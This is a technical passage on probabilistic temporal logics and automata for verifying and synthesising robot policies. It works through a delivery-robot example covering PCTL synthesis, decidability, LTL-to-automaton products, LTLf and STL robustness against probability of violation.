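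If the robot has only three attempts, the formula becomes ¬c U≤3 g, and the program adds up the chances of arriving on each attempt instead of solving an equation. The long route gives 0.5 + 0.499 × 0.5 + 0.499² × 0.5, or 0.874. The short route gives 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.08² × 0.9, or 0.978. The short route is now better because a robot on the long route has a 0.124 probability of still being at the start after three attempts.

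Neither policy is the best one. Backward induction finds the best policy by starting from the last attempt:

1. With one attempt left, the short route gives 0.90 and the long route 0.50, so the robot should take the short route.
2. With two left, the short route gives 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972 and the long route 0.50 + 0.499 × 0.90 = 0.949. The short route wins again.
3. With three left, the short route gives 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.972 = 0.978 and the long route 0.50 + 0.499 × 0.972 = 0.985. The robot should start with the long route.

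The long route is better whenever the chance of success after a failed attempt is above 0.955 (0.4 divided by 0.419). With two attempts in reserve, that chance is 0.972, so the cautious long route is better even though the robot will probably have to repeat the attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Always short | Always long | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 (short) |
| 2 | 0.972 | 0.750 | 0.972 (short twice) |
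| 3 | 0.978 | 0.874 | 0.985 (long, then short twice) |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.996 (long four times, then short twice) |
| No limit | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.998 (always long) |

The best policy for three attempts has to count them, even though the robot's surroundings look the same each time. It also collides with probability 0.012, compared with 0.002 for always taking the long route. A designer who cares more about collisions than late deliveries can set a separate bound on collisions, for instance with P≥0.87(¬c U≤3 g) ∧ P≤0.002(F≤3 c). Always taking the long route satisfies both bounds.

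### Some policy or every policy

With three attempts, the robot's success probability ranges from 0.874 to 0.985, depending on the policy. The formula P≥0.87(¬c U≤3 g) therefore holds under every policy, P≥0.98(¬c U≤3 g) holds under some policy, and P≥0.99(¬c U≤3 g) holds under none.

When a formula contains more than one P, one must choose whether each may have its own policy or all must share one, a choice that Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues (2022) warn readers not to overlook in *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL*. In model checking on an MDP, each probability operator may have its own policy. In synthesis, which is the search for a policy to run on the robot, one policy has to serve for all of them. Consider P≥0.9(X g) ∧ P≥0.99(¬c U g), where the until has no deadline. The short route achieves the first bound and the long route achieves the second, so a model checker that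 picks a policy for each operator reports success. But to arrive at the first attempt with probability 0.9, the robot has to begin with the short route, after which its chance of completing the task is at most 0.980, so no single policy meets both bounds.

A policy may also need both memory and randomness, even when the formula contains no nesting. The formula P≥0.67(X g) ∧ P≤0.01(F c) expresses the trade-off between speed and collisions from the single-delivery example, where neither route was good enough if the robot always took it first. The mixed policy from that example, which takes the short route with probability 0.44 on the first attempt and the long route on every later attempt, satisfies both bounds. If the robot does not track which attempt it is on and uses the same mixture every time, its collision probability rises to 0.014, above the 0.01 bound.

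### Finding one policy for a nested formula

Checking PCTL on an MDP is decidable, but synthesis is not. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* that no algorithm can decide, for every MDP and PCTL formula, whether some history-dependent policy satisfies the formula. The problem is "highly" undecidable, meaning that it remains undecidable even with an oracle for the halting problem. The proof uses only the operators F=1, F>0, G=1 and F=5/8, where F=5/8 means "eventually, with probability exactly 5/8". Any number strictly between 0 and 1 could replace 5/8. The problem is also undecidable for finite-memory policies.

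Without F=5/8, the problem for deterministic policies is decidable in exponential time, and finite memory is enough. The difficulty of synthesis therefore comes from the numerical thresholds, which are also what make PCTL useful for comparing policies.

Later researchers have looked for decidable cases that keep numerical probability thresholds. Bordais and colleagues studied formulas that impose a condition about the near future at every moment, such as "always, the probability of reaching a good state within 5 steps is at least 0.95". Their logic can also compare probabilities, for example to require that a good state within 5 steps is at least twice as likely as a bad one within 10. They give an algorithm for deterministic policies with unlimited memory, which they believe is the first for such policies with numerical thresholds. The problem is undecidable if the policy may randomise.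 Song, Feng and Zhang found that the problem is also decidable for co-safe properties, which a system can satisfy in finite time, such as reaching a goal.

| Requirement | Policies allowed | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any PCTL formula | deterministic, no memory | yes, NP-complete |
| Any PCTL formula | randomised, no memory | yes, in exponential time |
| Any PCTL formula | any memory | no |
| Only F=1, F>0 and G=1 | deterministic, any memory | yes, in exponential time |
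| Condition on the next k steps, at every moment | deterministic, any memory | yes, in doubly exponential time |
| Condition on the next k steps, at every moment | randomised, any memory | no |
| Co-safe PCTL | randomised, any memory | yes |

The literature is slightly inconsistent on two of these entries. Brázdil and colleagues give a polynomial-space bound for randomised policies without memory, which is better than exponential time, but Bordais and colleagues traced the claim to its source and found no convincing argument for it. For policies with memory, *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lists synthesis for full PCTL as unknown in a table but calls it undecidable in the introduction. The proof by Brázdil and colleagues shows that it is undecidable, since all four operators belong to PCTL.

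### Safety requirements beyond avoidance

Most methods for synthesising safe policies handle only requirements of the form "avoid a with probability at least p", or several of these at once. Ohlmann and colleagues extend them to continuing PCTL (CPCTL), a fragment of PCTL that allows such requirements to be nested. CPCTL has no "or" and no X, and it allows negation only on atomic propositions. Its only temporal form is Φ W (Φ ∧ Ψ), which means that Φ holds forever, or at least up to and including a moment when Ψ holds. CPCTL can express the formula for the two buildings, P≥0.6(G P≥0.5(G ¬c)).

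The CPCTL-VI algorithm keeps a list of achievable combinations for each state of the MDP. A combination records which parts of the formula a policy can make true from that state, along with a lower bound on the probability of each temporal part. The algorithm starts from what some policy can guarantee with probability 1. In each round it picks a probability for each action, chooses a combination for every possible next state, averages their lower bounds, and adds the result to the list if it improves on those already there. It stops when the initial state has a combination that meets every threshold. Each combination comes with a policy that achieves it, so the answer is sound.

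The algorithm finds a policy whenever one exists that could also meet slightly higher thresholds. If the required 0.95 is the highest probability any policy can reach, the algorithm may approach it forever without getting there. The published loop also never stops when the requirements are impossible, so the designer can't tell from a long run with no answer whether the requirements are impossible or only just achievable.

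Nested safety formulas can reject the safer of two actions. In an example from Ohlmann and colleagues, the first action leads with probability 1/2 to a permanently safe state and otherwise to a state with an even chance of an accident, so the overall chance of avoiding an accident is 3/4. The second action leads to an accident with probability 1/3 and to permanent safety otherwise, so the chance is only 2/3. The formula requires that, with probability at least 7/12, the agent always remains in states from which it has at least a 7/12 chance of avoiding an accident. The first action fails because half its runs pass through the state with an even chance, so only 1/2 of its runs meet the condition. The second action passes because 2/3 of its runs do.

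Their tests on grids show the same effect. A robot has to cross a slippery 7-by-7 grid with a wall down the middle and unsafe edges. The floor is moderately slippery on the right and much more slippery near the left edge. The best policy for the nested formula uses the right-hand corridor, which has a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe square but a lower chance of entering the most dangerous areas. On a larger grid with a gap in the wall, the best policy keeps close to the wall. The tests are small and don't compare against another method, because none existed for this kind of formula.

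A designer might reasonably prefer the second action, for instance if every period in a high-risk state requires a human to stand by. If only the number of accidents matters, the nested formula is the wrong requirement, and a single bound on P(G ¬c) would select the better action.

### Contradictory requirements

Before building a system, a designer may want to know whether its PCTL requirements contradict each other. This is easy to see in some cases. For example, P≥0.9(F g) and P≥0.2(G ¬g) can't both be true, because the two path formulas are opposites and their probabilities add up to 1. But Chodil and Kučera proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary PCTL formula is satisfiable (true in at least one Markov chain) or valid (true in every Markov chain). Both questions had been open for over 30 years, and no such algorithm exists even for formulas whose only temporal operators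 are F and G.

Deciding whether a PCTL formula is satisfiable is difficult partly because some formulas are true only in infinite chains. One is P>0(G(¬a ∧ P>0(F a))), which means that, with positive probability, a never happens although it always remains possible. The outward-drifting random walk satisfies this formula if the walker starts at 1 and a is true only at 0, but no finite chain satisfies it. In LTL or CTL, every satisfiable formula has a finite model of bounded size, so an algorithm can search for one.

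The proof translates programs for a simple machine with two counters into PCTL formulas. Some Markov chain satisfies the formula exactly when the program can return to a chosen instruction infinitely often, and no algorithm can decide whether a program can do this. Each state of the chain encodes a counter as a pair of probabilities. Because PCTL formulas constrain averages, splitting a state into several others whose probabilities average to the same pair leaves the formula true but can destroy the number that the pair encodes. Chodil and Kučera avoid this by using only pairs that are corners of a convex shape, because a corner is never an average of other points in the shape.

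PCTL therefore has no proof system that is both sound and complete. Such a system would let a program list every valid formula, which the result rules out. No tool is guaranteed to detect every contradiction in a list of requirements, or to confirm every case where one requirement implies another, however long it runs, though it can still prove many individual cases.

Checking a particular finite chain still takes polynomial time, so a team that has modelled its robot can find out whether the model meets all its requirements. If it does not, the team may be unable to learn whether any robot could meet them. Several restricted problems are decidable, including satisfiability for qualitative PCTL and for formulas that refer only to a bounded number of future steps.

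### Learning thresholds from examples

All of this requires a formula. Roy and colleagues built a tool, PriTL, that infers one from examples. Given a set of good Markov chains and a set of bad ones, it finds a short PLTL formula that is true of all the good chains and none of the bad. The chains might describe an agent's behavior under well-trained and badly trained policies.

PriTL goes through LTL formulas in order of size and computes the probability of each one in every chain. If the lowest probability among the good chains exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, the tool puts the threshold halfway between the two and returns the result. If no single formula works, it joins promising candidates with "and" or "or". It also takes shortcuts to reduce the work, such as discarding formulas that have probability 0 in every state of every good chain.

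Roy and colleagues tried PriTL on Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes and often slips sideways. In one trial, ten good policies had learned to reach a campsite without falling into a hole, and ten bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. PriTL took 1.8 seconds to return P>0.76[G ¬h], where h means "in a hole". The hardest of the five such trials, in which the good policies had to visit two campsites, took 24 seconds. The tool computed probabilities for 476 of the 7,314 formulas in its search space.

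PriTL may return a formula that is weaker than the actual task. In one example, it had to separate policies that did well at visiting campsite a and then campsite b from policies that did badly. With 10 example chains, it returned only P>0.97[F b]. With more, it returned P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b], which still leaves out the order of the visits. This formula separates the examples correctly, but used as a specification, it would accept an agent that visits the campsites in the wrong order.

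PriTL sets a threshold at the midpoint between good and bad chains, so a threshold of 0.5 could come from good chains at 1 and bad chains at 0, or from good chains at 0.53 and bad ones at 0.47. The threshold separates the two sets of examples, but it is no evidence that 0.5 is good enough for a robot in use.

In another experiment, Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol that parties A and B use to exchange secrets. For one to five secrets, the tool found that B was more likely to learn A's secrets first in one version than in the other. For six or seven secrets, it found no formula that distinguished the versions. Since the search is exhaustive within its limits, no single bounded LTL formula of size up to 6, with at most two levels of temporal operators, differs in probability by more than 0.05 between the versions in those cases.

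### Counterfactual questions

After a collision on the short route, an investigator might ask whether the robot would have arrived if it had taken the long one. PCTL and PLTL can express the probability of success under a different policy, but not the probability given what happened on that run. Kazemi and Paoletti proposed PCFTL (probabilistic counterfactual temporal logic), which adds an operator for this. The operator takes an observed run and a change, such as a different policy, and bounds the probability that a path formula would have held under that change.

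The MDP alone is not enough to answer such questions, because its table gives the probabilities for each route separately, but not how outcomes on the two routes are correlated. A wet floor might make both routes fail on the same occasions, or a trolley might block only the short one. On the 2 per cent of occasions when the short route leads to a collision, the long route might have succeeded at the first attempt every time or never, since both are consistent with its overall success rate of 0.50. The chance that the robot would have collided on the long route as well could be anything from 0 to 0.05.

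PCFTL requires a structural causal model, which specifies what would have happened under each action in the same random circumstances. Ordinary trials can't confirm that part of the model, because a robot can take only one route in each trial.

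## Stochastic automata and how the probability of a task is computed

So far, each probability has come from a few equations for a model with three or four states. To handle any LTL formula on any finite MDP, a program combines the MDP with an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a trace one step at a time. The literature on this method is confusing because "stochastic automaton" and "probabilistic automaton" have at least three meanings.

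### Three meanings of "stochastic automaton"

The term "stochastic automaton" can refer to a random model of the system itself. Markov chains and MDPs are automata in this sense, and so are the probabilistic automata that Roberto Segala introduced in the 1990s for systems with several interacting parts. In Segala's model, unlike in an MDP, the same action in the same state can have several probability distributions over the next state, and the choice among them is nondeterministic.

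The term "stochastic automaton" can also refer to an ordinary automaton that tracks a task while the system behaves randomly. This automaton has no randomness of its own, and its moves are unpredictable only because it reads a trace from a random system.

Lastly, an automaton can make random moves while it reads, so the same trace may take it to different states on different occasions. Michael Rabin introduced such automata for finite words in 1963. Huth, Piterman and Wagner point out in *p-Automata* that Rabin's automata give each input a probability of acceptance. Their own p-automata instead read an entire Markov chain and either accept or reject it. For every PCTL formula, there is a p-automaton that accepts exactly the chains that satisfy the formula.

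Computing the probability of an LTL task requires a random model and a task automaton, but no automaton that makes random moves.

### A task automaton for an errand

Suppose the delivery robot must now collect a parcel at a pick-up point and then bring it to the goal, without colliding on the way:

¬c U (pickup ∧ (¬c U g))

The robot starts in a hall, from which it can head for the pick-up point or the goal. As on the long route, either trip has a probability of 0.50 of arriving, 0.499 of staying in the hall and 0.001 of a collision, which is permanent. The robot can return to the hall from either place without risk, and it can wait wherever it is.

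A program first translates the formula into an automaton. Four states are enough here:

| Automaton state | Next state |
|---|---|
| No parcel | Parcel, if pickup is true; Failed, if c is true; otherwise no change |
| Parcel | Delivered, if g is true; Failed, if c is true; otherwise no change |
| Delivered | Delivered |
| Failed | Failed |

This automaton is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the propositions true at the next step determine its next state. It is also a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite trace if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The accepting state is Delivered, which the automaton never leaves, so one visit is enough for this errand, but a patrol needs the full condition of infinitely many visits.

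### The product

Next, the program forms the product of the MDP and the automaton. Each product state pairs a location with an automaton state, such as (hall, Parcel). When the robot acts, its location changes with the MDP's probabilities, and the automaton then moves according to what is true at the new location. Under action a, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading the label of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise.

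Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the robot corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probabilities. Katoen (2011) notes this for Markov chains in *Verifying Continuous-Time Markov Chains*. The errand's four locations and four automaton states make 16 pairs, but the robot can reach only nine. For example, it can't be at the pick-up point in the state No parcel.

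The product gives the robot the memory it needs. The best trip from the hall depends on whether the robot already has the parcel, which its location does not record. In the product, (hall, No parcel) and (hall, Parcel) are different states, so a policy can choose the next trip from the current pair alone.

### End components

The program now has to find out where in the product the robot can satisfy the acceptance condition. It looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states, with at least one permitted action in each, that meets two conditions:

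- No permitted action can take the robot out of the set.
- The permitted actions allow the robot to get from any state in the set to any other.

End components matter because, under any policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the robot takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome of that action almost surely occurs infinitely often too. Therefore, no action that the run keeps using can lead outside the states that it keeps visiting.

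A robot that chooses randomly among the permitted actions in an end component visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1. If one of these states is accepting, the robot can satisfy the Büchi condition almost surely from anywhere in the component. If none is, a run that stays there forever fails. The program can check this from the graph, without using the exact probabilities. In a Markov chain, which has no actions to choose, the same test applies to the groups of states that a run can enter but never leave.

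In the errand's product, each end component is a single state. Two locations can't belong to the same end component because every trip out of the hall might end in a collision, from which the robot can't return. The accepting components are the four pairs that contain Delivered, including the one where the robot collides after the delivery, because the formula doesn't constrain what happens after that point. The state where the robot waits in the hall forever without the parcel is also an end component, but it isn't accepting.

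Suppose the building has a fenced lane between docks A and B, where a trip fails half the time but can't cause a collision. The patrol task is G F A ∧ G F B, and its automaton passes through an accepting state each time the robot has visited A and then B. In the product, the lane forms an end component with an accepting state, so a robot inside the lane can patrol forever with probability 1. If the robot must first reach the lane by a trip with the same odds as the long route, the task's highest probability is 0.998. Without the fence, no end component contains both docks, and the highest probability is 0 however small the risk of collision on each trip.

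### The best probability of success

What remains is to maximise the probability of reaching an accepting end component. Let x be the highest probability of success from (hall, No parcel) and y the highest from (hall, Parcel). With the parcel, the robot only has to make a single delivery with the long route's odds, so y is about 0.998. Without the parcel, it should head for the pick-up point:

x = 0.50y + 0.499x, so x = 0.998y, or about 0.996

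The errand succeeds with probability 0.998², because the robot must complete both legs and each succeeds with probability 0.998. Heading for the goal without the parcel would be worse. Unless it collided, the robot would end up in the hall having made no progress, so its probability of success would be 0.999x, where x is the probability of success from the hall.

Waiting complicates the calculation slightly. A robot that waits in the hall for one step has the same chance of success as before, so this action contributes only the equation x = x. Setting both x and y to 1 would then solve the equations for the best action, so the program has to take the smallest solution. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) explains that a system of linear equations is enough for a Markov chain, while an MDP needs a linear program. The linear program minimizes the probabilities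 while keeping each at least as large as the value of every available action. A robot that always waits never delivers anything, so the program must also avoid choosing "wait" as the best action just because it ties with a useful trip.

### Why guessing fails

Translating a formula into an automaton is harder than the errand example suggests. Many standard translations produce a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves for the same input. Computer scientists call the choice among these moves a guess. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs is accepting.

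A nondeterministic automaton can have far fewer states than an equivalent deterministic one. For example, the formula F(ring ∧ X¹⁰ answer) means that someone rings and gets an answer exactly ten steps later. A nondeterministic automaton can check this with 12 states by guessing which ring will get the answer and then counting to ten. A deterministic automaton has to record whether anyone rang at each of the last ten steps, so it needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

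In ordinary model checking, the automaton's guesses cause no problem, because the program searches the graph for one bad run and can choose the guesses based on the whole run. In the product with an MDP, each guess becomes an extra choice that the agent's policy must make based only on the past.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a or b is true at the next step, and the task is X a ∨ X b, "next a or next b". The formula has probability 1. An automaton for this task might first move to one of two states, one that requires a and one that requires b. It must make this move before the toss, and either move is right half the time, so the product gives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1.

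Repeated guesses can make the error as large as possible. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an automaton that accepts every sequence of a's and b's but has to guess each letter in advance. If a fair coin picks the letters, n guesses in a row are all right with probability 1/2 to the power n, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the product gives a probability of 0 instead of 1. The product can underestimate the best probability but can't overestimate it, because an accepting run still proves that the trace satisfies the formula.

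### Automata that work for MDPs

The obvious remedy is a deterministic automaton, but deterministic Büchi automata can't express some LTL formulas, such as F G a ("from some point on, always a"). Suppose such an automaton accepted exactly the traces that satisfy F G a. After enough a's in a row, it would have to visit an accepting state. If we then inserted a step without a, it would have to visit one again after enough further a's. Repeating this forever gives a trace with infinitely many accepting visits and infinitely many steps without a. The automaton would accept this trace even though the trace doesn't satisfy F G a.

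Deterministic Rabin automata solve this with an acceptance condition made up of pairs of sets of states (L, K). They are also named after Michael Rabin, but they make no random moves. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. For F G a, two states are enough, one for "a was just true" and one for "a was just false". L contains the "false" state and K contains the "true" one. To check an MDP, the program takes each pair in turn, deletes the states in L from the product, and looks for end components in the remainder that contain a state from K. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, but it may be enormous. Katoen gives an upper bound of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n, which is about four billion when n is 5. The errand's formula is longer than that and needs only four states, so the bound is a poor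 guide to the size of the automaton for a typical task.

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has an initial part, which may be nondeterministic, and a deterministic part, which contains all the accepting states and which the automaton never leaves once it enters. For F G a, the move from the initial part to the deterministic part is a guess that a will be true from then on, and the deterministic part checks this. The guess does not lower the agent's maximum probability of satisfying the formula, because the agent can delay it until it has entered an end component where it can keep a true forever.

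Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, translate any LTL formula directly into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The automaton guesses which of the formula's "always" parts will eventually be true for good, then checks the guess. It can be much smaller than a Rabin automaton. Sickert and Křetínský, in *MoChiBA*, used such automata to extend PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, because the size of the product limits these calculations in practice.

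However, only some limit-deterministic automata, including those from the usual constructions, give correct probabilities for MDPs. The automaton that guesses between a and b before the toss is limit-deterministic because all its moves after the first are deterministic. It fails because it can't delay its guess until after the toss.

Hahn and colleagues define the property these applications need. An automaton is good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability that the MDP's trace satisfies the task. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the same idea as a game against nature, in which the automaton's nondeterministic choices must not prevent the player from achieving the highest probability. All deterministic automata have the property, and so do suitable limit-deterministic ones.

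Some automata outside these classes are also good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues construct "slim" automata, which have at most two possible moves for the same input and need not be limit-deterministic, and use a simulation argument to prove that they have this property. If automaton A can match every move of automaton B, accepts whenever B does, and accepts no trace that B rejects, then A is good for MDPs whenever B is. This holds because a policy that works with B can be copied step by step in A without knowledge of the future.

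Slim automata have no particular advantage over suitable limit-deterministic ones in ordinary model checking, because the program works backwards from the accepting end components and easily identifies the right guess. A learning agent without a model has to find the right guess by trial and error, so having fewer choices helps. Learning methods also turn automata into rewards. For example, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes reward machines, in which an agent collects a reward on each move of a deterministic automaton.

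### How hard the problem is

Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) determined the worst-case complexity of checking LTL on random systems. For Markov chains the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Checking LTL on an ordinary finite graph is also PSPACE-complete, so randomness alone does not raise the complexity class. For MDPs the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm needs doubly exponential time on some inputs, whatever translation it uses.

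The length of the formula causes the explosion. Once the program has a deterministic automaton, the remaining computation takes time polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton. This suits robotics reasonably well, because a task may take one line to write while the model of the building has millions of states. Even so, an automaton with 1,000 states can make the product up to 1,000 times as large as the model.

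Markov chains are easier because a program can sometimes add the probabilities that different guesses succeed. An automaton is unambiguous if no trace has more than one accepting run. The automaton for "next a or next b" is unambiguous because only one of its guesses can be right for a given toss. On the coin's chain, guesses a and b each succeed with probability 1/2, which gives the correct total of 1. According to *Linear-Time Model Checking Branching Processes* (2021), unambiguous automata lead to algorithms for Markov chains that use only polynomial memory.

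The same trick fails for an MDP. Suppose the agent, rather than a coin flip, decides whether a or b comes next. The best policy for the guess a succeeds with probability 1, and so does the best policy for the guess b. Their sum, 2, isn't a valid probability of success because the agent can't follow both policies.

Researchers are still finding more compact automata for chains. The traces with a finite beginning and an endlessly repeated loop determine the language of such an automaton, and Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork (2026) use this fact in *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata*. In their families of automata, a leading automaton reads the beginning, and a second one, which depends on where the first stopped, checks the loop. Such a family can be exponentially smaller than a deterministic Rabin automaton.

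Their algorithm forms the product of the chain with the leading automaton and finds the groups of states that a run can't leave. It tests each group with the loop automaton for any one of the group's states, then computes the probability of reaching a group that passes. The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the chain and the family. Translating LTL into a family of deterministic automata unavoidably causes a doubly exponential blow-up, but the blow-up is only singly exponential if the automata may be unambiguous instead. For unambiguous families, they have a polynomial algorithm only when the leading automaton is deterministic, and the complexity of the general case is open.

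### Tasks that end

Much of this machinery is needed because LTL evaluates formulas on infinite traces. A robot that delivers one parcel does not need acceptance conditions for infinite runs. Finite-trace LTL (LTLf) has the same formulas but evaluates them on finite traces, so X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) counts a run of an MDP as successful if at least one finite prefix satisfies the formula, as though the robot could declare the task complete at that point.

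This changes the meaning of some formulas. The formula G ¬c alone is true of the one-step trace in which the robot has just started, so the robot could declare success without moving. The designer has to combine it with a goal, as in G ¬c ∧ F g, which here means the same as ¬c U g because the robot can stop on arrival. On a finite trace, the patrol formula G F g and the formula F G g are both true exactly when g holds at the last step, so LTLf is suitable for errands but not for endless patrols.

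Wells and colleagues compared two ways to find the policy with the highest probability of success. One reduces the problem to standard LTL. It gives the robot an extra action, "terminate", which leads to a permanent final state. A new proposition, alive, is true everywhere except in that state, and the translated formula requires the robot to complete its task while alive is true and then terminate. Standard LTL tools can then find the policy.

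The other method translates the LTLf formula directly into a deterministic automaton for finite words and forms its product with the Markov decision process. The program then only has to maximise the probability of reaching an accepting state and doesn't need to find end components. Both methods have the same worst-case complexity, but the direct one scaled better in the benchmarks by Wells and colleagues. Both can also show that no policy reaches a required probability such as 0.95. Wells and colleagues point out that some reward-based planners can't always do this, because these planners' approximations give only lower bounds that converge in the limit.

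### Automata that make random moves

A probabilistic Büchi automaton makes random moves instead of nondeterministic choices. For each state and input, it either has fixed probabilities for the next state or has no move. The probability of accepting a trace is the total probability of the runs that visit an accepting state infinitely often. *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer) counts a trace as accepted if this probability is above 0.

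One of their examples has two states, which we can read as a full and an empty battery. The trace lists minutes of charging (a) and trips (b). Each minute of charging fills an empty battery with probability 1 − λ and otherwise leaves it empty. A trip empties a full battery, but if the battery is already empty, the automaton has no move and the run fails. The accepting runs are those in which the battery powers infinitely many trips.

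After k minutes of charging, a trip succeeds with probability 1 − λ^k. With λ = 1/2, if the robot charges for ten minutes before every trip, each trip succeeds with probability 0.999, but the probability that every trip in an endless series succeeds is 0, so the automaton rejects this trace. If the robot charges for one minute before the first trip, two before the second, and so on, the probability that every trip succeeds is about 0.29, and the automaton accepts the trace. No ordinary finite automaton accepts exactly the same traces, because acceptance depends on how quickly the charging times grow.

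Whether the automaton accepts a trace can also depend on the exact value of λ. Suppose a trace has two trips after one minute of charging each, four after two minutes each, eight after three minutes each, and so on. The probability that every trip succeeds is positive only if the failure probabilities have a finite sum. Those for the 2^i trips with i minutes of charging add up to (2λ)^i, so the total is finite only if λ is below 1/2. The automaton therefore accepts this trace when λ is 0.49 and rejects it when λ is 0.51. Qualitative verdicts on finite Markov chains, by contrast, do not depend on exact probabilities.

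This sensitivity makes basic questions about probabilistic Büchi automata undecidable. No algorithm can always determine whether such an automaton accepts at least one trace, whether it accepts every trace, or whether two of them accept the same traces. If a designer used one as a specification, no algorithm could decide in general whether some run of a finite graph satisfies it, even though the graph contains no randomness.

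The proof starts from an undecidable problem about Rabin's automata for finite words. The problem is to decide whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 1 − ε or accepts every word with probability at most ε, where ε is below 1/2 and one of the two is guaranteed to hold. Baier, Bertrand and Größer build a version of the battery automaton in which each minute of charging becomes a word for Rabin's automaton to read, and λ becomes the probability that it rejects the word. They add a second automaton that accepts only traces whose charging times would be too short if λ were 1 − ε or more. Some trace satisfies both automata exactly when Rabin's automaton accepts some word with probability above 1 − ε. An algorithm that could decide whether such a trace exists would therefore solve the original problem.

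The proof also has consequences for planning with hidden states, because a trace acts like a policy that chooses actions without observations. If an automaton must instead accept a trace with probability 1, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether it accepts at least one trace. But automata with this stricter condition can't express F G a, which a deterministic Rabin automaton can express with two states.

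## Noisy continuous signals: safety margin against probability of violation

The logics discussed so far describe facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot has collided". A robot's sensors and motors work with continuous quantities, such as position, speed and distance from the nearest wall. Engineers often specify tasks for such systems in signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. STL also has a robustness value, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. This value contains no probabilities, although it can look like a measure of how safe the robot is.

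### Timed operators and the robustness value

The atomic formulas of STL are predicates of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the system's state x. For example, "the robot is within 0.5 m of the dock" becomes 0.5 − y ≥ 0, where y is the distance to the dock in metres. The operators G, F and U mean the same as in LTL, except that each has a time interval. G[0,60] φ means that φ holds throughout the next 60 seconds. F[0,50] G[0,10] (0.5 − y ≥ 0) holds if the robot reaches the dock within 50 seconds and stays for 10, so a 60-second recording is enough to check it.

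The robustness value ρ follows the structure of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| φ ∨ ψ | max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)) |
| G[a,b] φ | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Suppose a robot must stay on a raised platform for three seconds and get within 0.5 m of the dock during that time. Its distances from the platform's edge, measured once a second, are 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.1 m, and its distances from the dock are 3.0, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.2 m. The "always" part has robustness 0.6, the smallest distance from the edge. The "eventually" part has robustness 0.3, because the robot's closest approach to the dock is 0.3 m inside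 the 0.5 m limit. The whole formula takes the smaller of the two, 0.3, so the run would still satisfy it if every distance were off by less than 0.3 m.

The robustness value depends on how the designer writes the predicate. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a round obstacle of radius 1.2 by requiring the squared distance from its centre, minus 1.2², to be at least 0. A point one unit outside the obstacle then has robustness 2.2² − 1.2² = 3.4. If the predicate used distance minus 1.2 instead, the point would have robustness 1, although the same runs would satisfy the formula.

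### A larger margin with a larger risk

Suppose the robot can take either of two paths along the platform, and must never cross the edge (x ≥ 0 throughout). Path A runs 1 m from the edge and path B runs 0.5 m from it, so the planned paths have robustness 1 and 0.5. The robot's actual distance from the edge differs from the plan by a Gaussian error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m on path A, where the floor is wet, and 0.1 m on path B.

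| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned margin | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| Margin in standard deviations | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of being over the edge at one instant | 2.3% | 0.00003% |
| Chance of being over it at least once in 100 independent instants | 90% | 0.003% |

Path A has twice the margin and is about 30,000 times as likely to end in a fall. What matters for the probability is the size of the margin relative to the noise, and the number of times the noise gets a chance to exceed it. The robustness value of the plan contains neither. (The robustness value of a recorded run does settle whether that run crossed the edge, but by then it is too late to choose the other path.)

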